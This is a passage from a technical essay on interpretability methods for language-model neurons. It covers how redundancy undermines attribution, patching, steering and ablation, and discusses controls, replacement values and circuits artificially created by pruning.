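These corrections bring the estimate closer to the effect of patching one component. They can't solve the problem of redundancy, because that effect may be zero. If a neuron has a perfect substitute, patching it alone has no effect, so zero is the correct AtP\* score.

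The same objection applies to a statistical check in the paper. After setting aside the components with high estimates, Kramár and colleagues patch random subsets of the rest to set an upper bound on the size of any effect they missed. A random subset is unlikely to contain a whole redundant group. If each subset includes half of the remaining neurons, it contains all of a six-neuron group once in 64 tries. If it includes one in ten, this happens once in a million tries.

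### Better gradients and the neurons they still miss

Arora and colleagues found the 200-neuron agreement circuits with RelP (relevance patching), which computes the gradient in a substitute model that treats each nonlinear step as multiplication by a fixed number. For example, normalisation divides by the size recorded on the prompt, and each attention head keeps its attention weights from that prompt. Where a gated neuron multiplies two values, they halve the gradient so that the contribution isn't counted twice. RelP needs one backward pass. Their main alternative, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over several values between the source activation and the clean one. It took ten passes and gave worse circuits.

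RelP works well when the contributions of many neurons add up, because it credits each neuron with what it added on a given prompt, but it misses some forms of substitution. In the small network by Shrikumar and colleagues, a hidden unit stays off when either of two inputs is on. With both inputs on, RelP would multiply the signal through that hidden unit by 0 and give both inputs a score of 0.

Integrated gradients also fail here if the experimenter changes one input at a time, as Arora and colleagues define the method for a neuron. While $x_1$ goes from 0 to 1, $x_2$ stays at 1 and the hidden unit stays off, so the gradient is 0 the whole way. If the experimenter raises both inputs together from 0 to 1, each gets a score of 0.5, and the scores add up to the full effect. But to choose those two inputs, the experimenter must already know that they belong together. Moving every neuron at once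 avoids that choice, but the scores then don't show which neurons can replace one another.

The agreement circuits are also not specific to a single prompt. Arora and colleagues averaged the scores over 300 pairs of sentences for each sentence pattern and tested the circuits on 40 other pairs. A neuron that matters for only one of the 300 pairs would have a low average score and would probably be left out of the circuit.

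### Finding groups that recur across prompts

Shilov and colleagues don't try to find a complete group for one prompt, but look for groups that recur across many. Their search in Llama-3.1-8B has four steps:

1. On each of ten million prompts, score every neuron at the last token by its activation times the gradient of the top word's log probability. Ignore the sign and keep the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer.
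2. Count how often each pair of neurons appears in these lists together. Link the pair if this happens on at least five prompts and much more often than chance predicts.
3. Divide the resulting graph into clusters with an algorithm called Leiden, using six settings (resolutions) that range from coarse to fine. Remove 17 "always on" neurons and discard clusters of more than 128.
4. On another ten million prompts, test whether each cluster is necessary and sufficient within some of its layers, and whether those layers matter to the prediction at all.

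The comparison with chance uses a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which a count exceeds its expected value. Suppose two neurons each appear in the lists for 1% of the ten million prompts. If they were unrelated, they would share about 1,000 prompts, with a standard deviation of about 32. Shilov and colleagues require a z-score of at least 8, so the pair would have to share about 1,250. For two neurons that each appear on only 1,000 prompts, the expected number of shared prompts is 0.1, and the minimum of five is the stricter rule.

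Ranking the neurons by score helps when the model is confident, because a neuron with a tiny score can still be among the top five in its layer. Confidence doesn't change the order of the scores when only two words compete, but it can when there are more.

Suppose after "an" the model gives 0.99 of its probability to vowel-initial words, including 0.75 to "essential". If a neuron raises the logits of all vowel-initial words equally, the log probability of "essential" rises at a rate of only 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, because its main competitors rise too. If a neuron raises only "essential", the rate is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. The neuron specific to "essential" therefore scores 25 times as high for the same activation and the same push on the logits. As a result, the "an" neurons could rank lower on the prompts where the group's combined effect is largest. Shilov and colleagues found them anyway, perhaps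 because millions of prompts include many on which vowel-initial words had a smaller share of the probability.

Before running the full search, they checked the scoring method on neurons that other researchers had already found. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) had identified 28 neurons in layer 18 of the same model that carry out base-10 addition. The model uses these neurons for plain sums and for questions about hours, months and weekdays. Feucht and colleagues used a slower method, which learns the directions in the model's activations that control the answer on a chosen task and then selects neurons whose write vectors align with those directions.

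Shilov and colleagues averaged their scores over 256 prompts for each type of question and took the top 40 neurons in layer 18.

| Type of question | Known neurons | Number in the top 40 | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 28 | 17 | 60.7% |
| Hours | 26 | 20 | 76.9% |
| Months | 16 | 13 | 81.3% |
| Weekdays | 15 | 14 | 93.3% |

This is a good result for a method that takes so little computation, but the test was easier than the real search. The layer to examine was already known, and the test averaged over hundreds of similar prompts and kept 40 neurons instead of five. Even so, the top 40 left out 11 of the 28 known addition neurons. Those 28 were selected by another method and may not be the complete group, so the other 23 neurons in the top 40 for addition could be errors or members that Feucht and colleagues missed.

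### How many prompts the groups explain

The search produced thousands of groups. On 10.3% of the new prompts, at least one group passed all the tests for at least one layer. The share was 8.7% for four or more layers and 3.3% for twelve or more. Shilov and colleagues call these prompts "explained", but the explanation covers only what the tested layers contribute. Other layers may contain neurons that support the same answer.

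In a smaller search over one million prompts, the real groups explained 9.94% of prompts, and shuffled groups, the random baseline, explained 2.91%. To make the shuffled groups, Shilov and colleagues randomly swapped neurons between groups within the same layer, so each group kept its size and its layers. Some shuffled groups probably passed because one influential neuron was enough to succeed in a single layer, whichever group it was in. The real groups explained more than three times as many prompts, so the combinations of neurons matter, but a success in one layer is weak evidence that all the members work together.

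In the smaller search, Shilov and colleagues also tried ranking neurons by activation alone, meaning how strongly they fire. The resulting groups explained between 2.5% and 2.7% of the prompts, slightly less than the shuffled groups, which had the advantage of containing neurons already selected as influential by their gradients. Ranking by gradient alone gave 6.31%. An experimenter who picks the neurons that fire most strongly on a prompt is therefore likely to leave out many that matter.

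Trying more cluster sizes would hardly help. The best single size explained 5.74% of prompts in the full search, and the six sizes together explained 10.28%. Using all 14 sizes tried raised this only to 10.37%. For the other 90% or so of prompts, either the prediction doesn't depend on a small group of neurons or the search failed to find the group. Shilov and colleagues don't claim to know how often each happens.

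Questions like the Lion King riddle are rare among the successes. When a language model sorted the groups from one resolution by function, common phrases accounted for 42.3% of the groups and 31.3% of the prompts explained. Retrieval and computation, which includes factual recall, copying and arithmetic, accounted for 3.7% of the groups and 2.9% of the prompts. The labels may be inaccurate, but the difference is large.

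### What a recurring group misses on a single prompt

An experimenter who starts from one of these groups may still disturb only part of what supports the answer on a new prompt. The search's cut-offs exclude some neurons. It keeps at most five neurons from layer 18 on any one prompt, so it can't list all 28 addition neurons together and has to combine results from different prompts. The addition group it found has eight neurons, in layers 18 and 19. A combination forms a link only if it occurs on at least five of the ten million prompts, which excludes any combination specific to one unusual question. Shilov and colleagues also left out the last two layers, because influence there was spread over more neurons.

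The clustering causes a different kind of omission because Leiden puts every neuron in exactly one cluster at each resolution, although a neuron may have several functions. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in layer 28 of the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B that promotes the word "John" both for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for an unrelated question about the author of the fourth Gospel. If each kind of question had its own group, this neuron would belong in both, but a single clustering would have to leave it out of at least one. Pooling the six resolutions allows some overlap but does not guarantee it.

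The search also covers only the last token. On the prompt "2+5=", some neurons might process the numbers as they appear, and others might add them at the equals sign. Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that their method would miss the connection between the two sets.

If removing a group has a large effect on a prompt, the neurons outside it can't fully replace it on that prompt. But a group can pass the causal tests while including neurons that contribute nothing. And if a group lacks an important redundant member, that neuron may preserve the output when the experimenter removes the others. The group then fails the necessity test, just as a group that never mattered would.

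Of the 20,339 prompts where the full "an" group passed the tests, 99.7% ended with the article "an" as the last token. This shows that the group has a specific job, but not that it contains every neuron that does this job.

### Choosing neurons by what they represent

Looking up neurons whose descriptions match the subject of the prompt, instead of searching for the group, may miss redundant neurons that are only weakly active on that prompt. Tigges and colleagues find that neurons are "concisely describable" and predictable, which makes the lookup more promising than it was a few years ago, but their descriptions predict strong activations.

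Descriptions of when a neuron fires can also omit what it does to the output. For example, the automated description of the "John" neuron doesn't mention John. Shone and Dunlap therefore look at what each neuron adds to the output on a particular prompt. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, which generally represent concepts related to the fact.

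This could help an experimenter choose which neurons to test for a prompt about *The Lion King*, such as those that add the concepts of lions, Disney films or villains. But a neuron for a related concept may not affect the answer, and even accurate descriptions of every candidate wouldn't show how many the model could lose before the answer changed. Some members of the group would also be hard to recognise. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron for Colorado that has a rare second use for tornadoes, and a researcher looking for tornado neurons would probably overlook it.

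## Steering only part of a group

An experimenter who has found only some of a group's neurons can try to compensate for the missing ones by steering the known ones more strongly. If the neurons' effects add, ablating three of 18 equal neurons removes only a sixth of the group's effect. Steering has no such limit, because a negative multiplier turns a neuron's support for the answer into opposition. But the other 15 neurons still support the original answer, so the three steered neurons have to overcome that support.

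### How hard the steered neurons must push

Suppose that $n$ neurons each add $a$ to the margin and that their effects add up. Multiplying all their activations by $\alpha$ changes the margin by $na(\alpha - 1)$. Multiplying only $m$ of them by $\beta$ changes it by $ma(\beta - 1)$. The two changes are equal when

$$\beta = 1 + \frac{n}{m}(\alpha - 1)$$

To match the effect of doubling all 18 neurons, three neurons need a multiplier of 1 + 6 × 1 = 7. To match the effect of ablating all 18, they need 1 + 6 × (−1) = −5. At −5, the three neurons subtract $15a$, which cancels the $15a$ from the untouched ones. A single neuron would need multipliers of 19 and −17.

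If the neurons contribute unequally, $n/m$ becomes the group's total contribution divided by the steered neurons' contribution. For example, if three neurons supply half the group's effect, steering them with a multiplier of only −1 matches full ablation.

The opposite approach is to change many neurons slightly. In its safety and toxicity steering tests, *CANS* (2026) multiplied 8,000 neurons at a time by 1.5 or 0.5. If each neuron contributed equally and their effects added up, 80 of them would need a multiplier of 51 to match the effect of multiplying all 8,000 by 1.5.

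### Why the prediction fails at large multipliers

Suppose a neuron's activation ranges from 0 to 6 on ordinary text and is 4 on the prompt under study. A multiplier of 7 sets it to 28, and a multiplier of −5 sets it to −20. The later layers never received such values in training, so they may not respond in proportion.

Normalisation alone keeps a group's contribution from growing in proportion to its activations. Suppose three neurons together write a vector of length 2, at right angles to the rest of the residual stream, which has length 10. Multiplying their activations by 7 lengthens their vector to 14 and the whole stream from about 10.2 to 17.2. After the model divides the stream by its length, the neurons' contribution has grown about fourfold instead of sevenfold, and everything else in the stream has shrunk by 41%, including parts unrelated to the group.

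Later neurons and attention heads also respond nonlinearly. In the dose experiments on true and false statements, these responses mostly levelled off once the signal had passed full reversal. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey of steering research, warns that an intervention can produce nonsensical text if it is too strong and may have no effect if it is too weak.

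However, an unusually large push doesn't always do visible harm. In *MoRFI* (2026), the steering strengths that best recovered knowledge in fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B moved the activations 1.9 to 3.9 times as far as the fine-tuning had. That steering used features from a sparse autoencoder, though, and a single neuron pushed equally far might behave differently.

### Steering an output with neurons it doesn't depend on

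Suppose each of the 18 neurons adds 0.5 to the margin and the rest of the model contributes −1, for a clean margin of 8. Removing three neurons lowers the margin to 6.5, and with two candidate words the probability of the answer falls only from 0.9997 to 0.9985. Multiplying the same three by −5 lowers the margin to −1, and the answer flips. Steering these three neurons can therefore change the answer, even though the model produces the same answer without them.

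The contrast is sharper under full substitution, where the output is $\min(1,\; x_1 + x_2)$ and both inputs start at 1. Multiplying only $x_1$ by $\beta$ gives

$$y = \min(1,\; 1 + \beta)$$

Removing the input ($\beta = 0$) leaves the output at 1, while reversing it ($\beta = -1$) lowers the output to 0.

Arora and colleagues steered small parts of the 257-neuron circuit for a question asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They picked 23 neurons by hand, using the neurons' automated descriptions, and sorted them into six clusters: "capital" and "state" (six neurons each), "say a capital" (four), "say Austin" (three), and "Dallas" and "Texas" (two each). They then chose one multiplier between −4 and 4 for each cluster.

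Steering changed the model's top prediction for every cluster except "state". When the researchers suppressed the two "Texas" neurons, for example, the model named capitals of other states. This is good evidence that the two neurons can influence which state the model uses, but other neurons may do so too. At a multiplier of −4, two neurons can cancel the contribution of eight untouched neurons of equal strength.

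Arora and colleagues also steered a single neuron from the "say a capital" cluster on 50 questions of this kind, using nine multipliers from 0 to 2. On most questions, they could change the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". The neuron's activation never changed sign, so this result doesn't depend on reversing the neuron's effect. Given the neuron's role, the answer probably changed as the multiplier fell towards 0. If so, the capital answer depended on much of this neuron's contribution on those questions. But they had picked the neuron with the highest attribution in its cluster, so it probably isn't typical.

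### What a failed attempt can mean

The failure of the "state" cluster has at least three possible explanations: the six neurons were too few, the multiplier was too weak, or the neurons have no causal role in this answer despite their descriptions. Work on "hallucination neurons" raises the same problem on a larger scale.

*H-Neurons* (2025) describes a small set of neurons associated with hallucination, in which a model presents false statements as fact. The paper multiplied these neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. Larger factors generally made models more likely to go along with false premises, misleading context, a user's doubts and harmful instructions.

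Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, tried similar steering on factual and other questions and found almost no effect. They selected fewer than 0.1% of the MLP neurons in each of three models and tested 200 new questions in each of six subject areas. In the subject area used to select the neurons, zeroing them changed the hallucination rate by 0.19 percentage points, and tripling their activations changed it by 0.06 points. Neither change was statistically significant.

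Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that many redundant neurons share responsibility for hallucination. The compensation formula shows how steering only some of them could hide an effect. If they had found a tenth of an additive group, tripling those neurons' activity would have had the same effect as multiplying the whole group's activity by 1.2. But they selected neurons whose activity predicted hallucination, and a neuron's activity can reflect a question's difficulty without influencing the answer. Their result doesn't show which explanation is right. It also doesn't directly contradict the earlier finding, since over-compliance and factual errors are different outcomes.

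In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) found signs that selecting neurons with a sparse classifier leaves out related ones. The classifier learns to predict hallucination from neuron activity, with a penalty that pushes most neurons' weights to zero. If the activity of two neurons rises and falls together, the second adds little information, so the classifier tends to keep only one. In Gemma 3 4B, 19 of the 22 selected neurons had a correlation stronger than 0.7 with a neuron that wasn't selected. Correlated neurons don't necessarily have the same effect on the answer, but when they do, this method will tend to select incomplete groups.

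Cavus and colleagues found a small causal effect. Zeroing nine neurons in Gemma 3 4B lowered its accuracy on trivia questions from 49.6% to 47.2%, and they report that zeroing random neurons from the same layers didn't reproduce this drop. The drop is odd, because if the neurons simply caused hallucination, switching them off should have raised accuracy. Doubling their activations didn't raise it either (49.0%).

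### Changing the number of steered neurons

Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, used 12 tasks, such as translating a word or naming a country's capital. They gave three models prompts without worked examples and added values to chosen units at the last token to make them do the task. They varied the number of steered units from 1 to 256, and also tested sets of several thousand. The units are coordinates of attention-head outputs, so the results may not carry over to MLP neurons.

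They first ranked units by a gradient-based estimate. In the simpler version, they steered the top units, multiplying all their natural activation differences by one shared factor. In the full version, they repeatedly adjusted which units to steer and how strongly to steer each one, taking account of the other units in the set. The table gives the lowest and highest average accuracy across the three models and two types of task.

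| Units steered | How the researchers set the strengths | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1% to 28% |
| 64 | One shared factor | 53% to 74% |
| 64 | Adjusted for each unit | 86% to 98% |
| 2,560 to 4,096 | One shared factor | 80% to 88% |
| 2,560 to 4,096 | Adjusted for each unit | 89% to 99% |

The full method did nearly as well with 64 units as with thousands, and for many tasks 4 to 32 units were enough. An experimenter who used one shared factor might still conclude that 64 units were too few. Steering a small set can therefore fail because the units or strengths were poorly chosen, even when a set of that size could work.

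Ernst and colleagues illustrated the problem using English–French translation in Llama 3.2 3B. Even among the 16 units with the highest estimated effects, some lowered the correct word's logit when steered. The logit also changed nonlinearly with strength, and the best strength differed between the two members of a pair. The compensation formula does not account for any of these complications.

Like the patching in the Lion King chains, these experiments show how few units can change the output, but they don't measure how many the model normally uses. They also suggest that some units are useful for steering in general. When Ernst and colleagues steered Gemma-2 9B towards 150 text concepts, using 256 units for each, 81 units appeared in more than 80% of the sets. A unit's inclusion in a successful set is therefore weak evidence that it represents that set's concept.

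Steering more neurons can also give worse results. In *Identifying and Transferring Reasoning-Critical Neurons*, Dong, Yan and colleagues (2026) steered MLP neurons in Qwen3-1.7B to improve its answers to competition mathematics. They compared each neuron's average activation in correct and incorrect solutions and added a fraction $\alpha$ of the difference, but only when a separate classifier predicted that the model would fail. Accuracy on problems from the 2024 AIME rose from 47.8% to 60.9%, while steering random neurons lowered it to 34.8%.

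Performance peaked at about 50 neurons and was around 6% lower with 2,000. It also peaked at $\alpha = 0.3$ and was back to the unsteered level by 0.7. Dong and colleagues conclude that the important neurons are few and that steering many others lowers performance. However, adding neurons at a fixed $\alpha$ also increases the total perturbation, so 2,000 neurons might do better with a smaller $\alpha$. The percentages come from only 23 problems, so the gain was three problems and the loss from using 2,000 neurons was one or two.

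In an exploratory forum report on Gemma-2-2B, based on about 20 hours of work, steering as few as five late-layer neurons could change the answer to a question about a state capital. In the instruction-tuned version, steering 2,000 neurons moved the margin only about half as far as needed to change a refusal. This weak evidence suggests that the number of neurons required varies greatly with the behaviour.

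### Varying group size and strength together

Testing several group sizes at several strengths can separate many of these explanations. The table shows the margins after steering that addition predicts for the group of 18 neurons with a clean margin of 8.

| Neurons steered | Multiplier 0.5 | Multiplier 0 | Multiplier −1 | Multiplier −5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.25 | 6.5 | 5 | −1 |
| 6 | 6.5 | 5 | 2 | −10 |
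| 9 | 5.75 | 3.5 | −1 | −19 |
| 18 | 3.5 | −1 | −10 | −46 |

If effects add up, only the total push $m(1 - \beta)$ matters. Steering three neurons at −5, nine at −1 or all 18 at 0 gives the same total push of 18, and so the same margin of −1. If an attempt failed because it used too few neurons or too little strength, mild steering should already move the margin slightly, and more of either should move it further. If the measured margins match at small multipliers but not at −5, the effects probably no longer add up at −5.

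If neurons in the group can instead substitute for one another, steering a small subset has little effect between multipliers of 1 and 0. The margin starts to fall only when the multiplier is negative or the experimenter steers enough of the group.

If the chosen neurons have no causal role, steering them at any given strength should change the output no more than steering random neurons at that strength. Adding other neurons to the set may eventually change the output, but the change should be just as large without the original neurons. If only very strong steering changes the output, and steering random neurons equally strongly has the same effect, the likely cause is general disruption.

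The experimenter should record the margin at each point as well as the accuracy. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026), which steered activation directions instead of individual neurons, found that accuracy rose sharply over a narrow range of strengths. Such a rise may mean only that the margins of many prompts crossed zero at similar strengths.

Testing six group sizes at nine strengths, with 20 random subsets of the candidate neurons for each combination, takes 1,080 interventions per prompt, or about one second at 1,000 interventions per second. Dong and colleagues varied the number of neurons and the strength separately, which covers one row and one column of the grid of sizes and strengths.

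## Replacement values, control groups and the side effects of larger ablations

Disturbing only part of a group can hide its effect. A larger ablation is more likely to reach the whole group, but it also removes unrelated neurons and steady signals that the rest of the model relies on. The output may then change for reasons that have little to do with the answer under study. This can happen when ablating as few as 12 neurons.

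### Twelve neurons that matter to every question

Yavuz gave Qwen3-0.6B ten questions about capital cities, each with two options, such as "A. Paris" and "B. Stockholm". For each question, Yavuz zeroed each neuron in layers 14 and 21 separately, then chose 12 by the same mix of measured and estimated effects as for the two-step questions. Removing all 12 lowered the margin between the right letter and the wrong one by 27%. Removing 12 random neurons from the same layers left it unchanged.

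The chosen neurons also passed other common checks. When Yavuz reworded the questions, subsets of these neurons ranked in almost the same order by strength of effect. Ablating neurons chosen on the first ten questions lowered the margin by 24% on ten new ones. An experimenter might conclude that the chosen neurons help the model recall capitals.

Yavuz then gave the same neurons the activations they have on other capital questions. This typically changed the margin by 1% or less, whether or not the other question had the same correct letter. Mean ablation had almost no effect either.

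The reason is that these activations hardly vary. They were typically about 2.5 in size, and differed by only about 0.12 from the neuron's average on other questions. Zeroing therefore changes an activation about 20 times as much. If the effect is proportional to the change, shifting every neuron by 0.12 in the harmful direction would lower the margin by only

$$27\% \times \frac{0.12}{2.53} \approx 1.3\%$$

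Zero ablation removed a nearly constant signal that the model relies on. Yavuz found no evidence that the neurons held information specific to Paris.

It isn't clear what the constant signal does. One neuron in layer 14 had the largest effect on all ten questions, and still did when Yavuz swapped the two options. A nearly constant activation can't indicate which letter is right, and a fixed push towards "A" would help on some questions and hurt on others. The neuron more likely affects how strongly later layers express a choice made elsewhere in the model, but Yavuz didn't test this. The replacement values also came only from capital questions in the same format, so the neurons could still hold information that all these questions share, such as the fact that the answer must be a letter.

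### What each control rules out

A random-neuron control applies the same intervention to different neurons. It rules out the possibility that removing any 12 neurons from those layers would do as much damage, but it doesn't show what the chosen neurons contribute.

A content-matched control gives the same neurons values from a similar prompt with different content. If zeroing the neurons changes the output but this replacement doesn't, the neurons supply something that both prompts share. If the replacement changes the output, the neurons' values on the original prompt matter. In Yavuz's two-step questions, for example, values from an unrelated chain lowered the margin.

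Random controls are often easy to pass. Most neurons contribute very little on any one prompt, so removing 12 at random hardly disturbs the model. A harder control matches the random neurons to the chosen ones by activation size as well as layer. It also helps to draw many random groups, because a single group doesn't show how much their effects vary. With $N$ random groups, of which $k$ have an effect at least as large as the chosen group's, a standard estimate of the probability of such a result by chance is

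$$p = \frac{1 + k}{1 + N}$$

With one random control group, $p$ can't fall below 0.5. Yavuz drew one group per question, so the evidence comes from the agreement between questions. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) chose the five strongest attention heads in GPT-2 small on one set of prompts and measured their effect on another. Comparing this effect with those of 1,000 matched control sets of heads gave $p = 0.001$, the smallest value that 1,000 draws allow.

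The random control matters more as the ablation grows. For each grammatical rule it tested, *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) selected the 1% of units most closely tied to that rule and replaced their activations with an average. Accuracy at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones fell by 7.88% on average. Doing the same to random units lowered it by 5.82%, so about three quarters of the drop didn't depend on choosing the right units.

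### How much damage the replacement value adds

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) describes two ways a replacement value can impair a model, deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes information about the prompt, and the experimenter wants to measure the effect of that loss. Spoofing gives later layers wrong information, because the new value either fits a different prompt or is inconsistent with the rest of the model's activations.

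Suppose a neuron's activation is 2 on half of all prompts and 4 on the other half, and the damage equals the square of the change in activation. Zeroing the neuron does damage of 4 or 16, so 10 on average. Resampling does no damage when the borrowed value is the same and damage of 4 when it differs, so 2 on average. Replacing the activation with its mean, 3, always does damage of 1. All three methods remove the information about which kind of prompt the model is reading, but zero ablation does ten times as much damage as mean ablation.

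Li and Janson proposed using whichever constant does the least damage, which they call optimal ablation:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\big[L(M(x; a),\, M(x))\big]$$

Here $M(x)$ is the intact model's output on prompt $x$, $M(x; a)$ is its output with the activation fixed at $a$, and $L$ measures the difference between them, for example by KL divergence. The average is over all the prompts in a task. In the toy example, $a^*$ is 3, the same as the mean. In a real network, the best constant may differ from the mean because later layers respond nonlinearly, so Li and Janson start from the mean and optimize the constant by gradient descent.

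By definition, no constant does less damage on average than $a^*$. Resampling can't do less either, because its expected damage is an average of the damage done by individual constants.

Li and Janson's 2024 comparison used GPT-2 small, already an old model, and sentences in which someone gives something to Mary or John. For the median attention head or MLP block, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. They attribute the extra damage from the other methods to spoofing, since replacing the output with the best constant removes just as much information about the prompt. The proportions could be very different for single neurons in newer models.

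Optimal ablation replaces a neuron's activation with the constant that disturbs the output least. This doesn't solve the problem of redundancy, since a neuron with good substitutes looks even less important than before. The method also requires a range of prompts. On a single prompt, the best constant is the neuron's own activation, so the replacement would change nothing. For a group, the experimenter has to find all the constants together because the best value for one neuron depends on which others are ablated.

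The choice between zero and mean ablation matters less when a neuron's average activation is close to zero. In the grammar experiments, the two methods produced almost the same pattern of drops in five of seven models (correlations of 0.988 to 0.999), all with mean activations near zero. In GPT-2, where the means were often far from zero, the correlation was only 0.541. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) also found little difference when it removed five attention heads important for school mathematics from Llama-3.1-8B. Performance fell by about 41% with zero ablation and 36% with mean ablation.

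Researchers don't agree on a default replacement value. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026), which studied models that score other models' answers, preferred zero ablation because its results varied less than those of mean ablation. But results can be stable for the wrong reason. Zero ablation of Yavuz's 12 neurons gave very consistent results because it removed the same constant signal every time.

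### Critical neurons and general collapse

Some units affect almost everything a model does. Qin, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, searched for them in 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They added random noise to one 30-token input text 100 times and ranked units by how much their activations changed. They then zeroed the units cumulatively in that order, one at a time, until the model's perplexity had risen at least tenfold. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. At a perplexity of 10, the model is as uncertain as if choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

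Qin and colleagues use "neuron" for a unit in any part of the model, although most of the critical ones were at the output step of an MLP. Between three and 45 critical neurons were enough to cause collapse, and in 12 of the 21 models it took five or fewer. Zeroing three neurons raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from about 10 to 22,400 in Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and from about 10 to $6 \times 10^{21}$ in Gemma-7B. After ablation, Llama-3.3-70B produced a string of backslashes when asked for the capital of France, and three models with 70 billion parameters or more scored zero on all seven benchmarks.

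These units would easily pass a random-neuron control, since zeroing as many as 1,000 random units raised perplexity only gradually. Removing them during the Lion King riddle would eliminate "Scar" along with the answer to every other question, so the loss would not be evidence that the units had anything to do with Scar. A larger ablated group is more likely to include a few of these units by accident.

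The damage also depends on the replacement value. In Llama-3.3-70B, halving the seven critical activations raised perplexity from 5.5 to only 6.1, and reversing their signs raised it to 26, but zeroing them raised it to 3.9 million. If later layers depended on the information in these activations, reversing them should do at least as much harm as zeroing them. Their size seems to matter more than their sign, perhaps because very large activations determine how much normalisation shrinks everything else, but Qin and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

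They found that perplexity stayed nearly normal while they zeroed the first units on the list, then jumped suddenly. They take this to mean that critical units compensate for one another until too few are left, which would make it a case of incomplete perturbation. But their curves show only cumulative removal in one fixed order, and a single decisive unit near the end of the list would produce the same jump.

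General damage is sometimes harder to detect. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) reports that zeroing certain individual weights in OLMo-7B raised perplexity about 4,400-fold, while accuracy on easy multiple-choice science questions fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. An experimenter who looked only at multiple-choice accuracy could seriously underestimate the damage.

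### Testing the same ablation on unrelated tasks

The best protection against mistaking general damage for a specific effect is to compare tasks. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, did this for six tasks, including addition and science questions, in five models. For each task, they collected the units that ranked in the top 10% by attribution on at least half of the prompts. They zeroed these units and measured the loss of accuracy on separate prompts, then repeated the test with the other five tasks' units. The specificity gap for task $A$ is

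$$\Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_A^B$$

where $\Delta_A^B$ is the accuracy lost on task $A$ when the experimenter removes task $B$'s units. For example, if removing the addition units lowers accuracy on addition by 60 points, and removing the other tasks' units lowers it by 58 points on average, the gap is only 2 points.

When the units were whole attention heads and MLP blocks, the gap was 0.7 or 5.4 points, depending on the attribution method. Yet on most tasks, removing these units did more damage than removing the same number of random units of the same types. Removing a group can therefore do more damage than a random control even when the group is almost useless for explaining one particular task.

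Groups of single neurons were much more specific. However, the neurons that recurred across a task made up only about 4% of the top-ranked neurons on a typical prompt. Removing these shared neurons still lowered accuracy substantially on most tasks, so a specific effect can still be detectable when the perturbation is incomplete.

Specificity also depends on the replacement value. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated neurons linked to language tasks in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The ratio of damage on language tasks to damage on tasks in other domains was about 12 with zero ablation, about 10 with mean ablation, and 49 when activations from an alternative input replaced the originals. This last ratio was higher than the one for zero ablation mostly because performance on language tasks fell further (by 19.6 rather than 8.5), and partly because performance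 on other tasks fell less. The alternative input may have pushed the model towards another answer as well as removing the original information, so the ratio of 49 doesn't purely measure how specialised the neurons are.

### How a search can create a circuit

Sufficiency tests have a different problem because a search that can choose any neurons to keep may find a set for which the removed neurons' contributions cancel out.

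Suppose the kept neurons add 4 to the margin, neuron A adds 5 and neuron B subtracts 5. The margin is 4 with all of them and still 4 after both A and B are removed. This makes the kept neurons look sufficient and A and B look irrelevant, even though removing A alone would lower the margin to −1 and flip the answer. A search that optimises the final output can choose among a huge number of sets, so it has many chances to find one where the removed neurons' effects cancel.

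Direct evidence shows that searches can go wrong in this general way. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models in which most weights are zero, then pruned them to isolate a small circuit for each task. A forum post, *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, describes tests of this pruning method on two-layer models trained on simple stories. In the ordinary task, the model had to continue "when leo ran to the beach," with "he", and a similar sentence about Mia with "she". The post's author then changed the required answers to "is" for male names and "when" for female ones.

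Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that produced these nonsensical answers with more than 95% accuracy, compared with about ten nodes for a similar result on the ordinary task. The need for more nodes is somewhat reassuring, but ordinary training would not have encouraged the model to learn the nonsense rule, so the pruning must have created most of this behaviour. Some nodes also changed roles. One responded to male names in the intact model and to female names in a pruned circuit.

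Part of the problem was normalisation, whose rescaling also offsets some ablations. When most nodes are ablated, this rescaling can amplify a few small contributions into a confident answer. When the post's author kept the normalisation factors at their original values, the circuits had to be much larger to perform equally well.

The objection is strongest when the search directly optimises the ablated model's output, as pruning does. It is weaker when researchers find groups by attribution or co-occurrence and then test them on new prompts, because these methods offer fewer opportunities to exploit a cancellation. Chance combinations sometimes pass, as shuffled groups did in the search by Shilov and colleagues, but less often than real groups.

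An experimenter can test for cancellation by removing different subsets of the other neurons instead of always removing all of them. If a set $K$ is truly sufficient, the output should survive whichever of the others stay active:

$$D_{KL}(p \,\|\, p_{K \cup R}) \leq \varepsilon \quad \text{for every set } R \text{ of other neurons}$$

Here $p$ is the intact model's distribution, $p_{K \cup R}$ is the distribution with only $K$ and $R$ active in the tested layers, and $\varepsilon$ is a small threshold. In the example with A and B, the kept neurons fail the test when the experimenter leaves B active without A.

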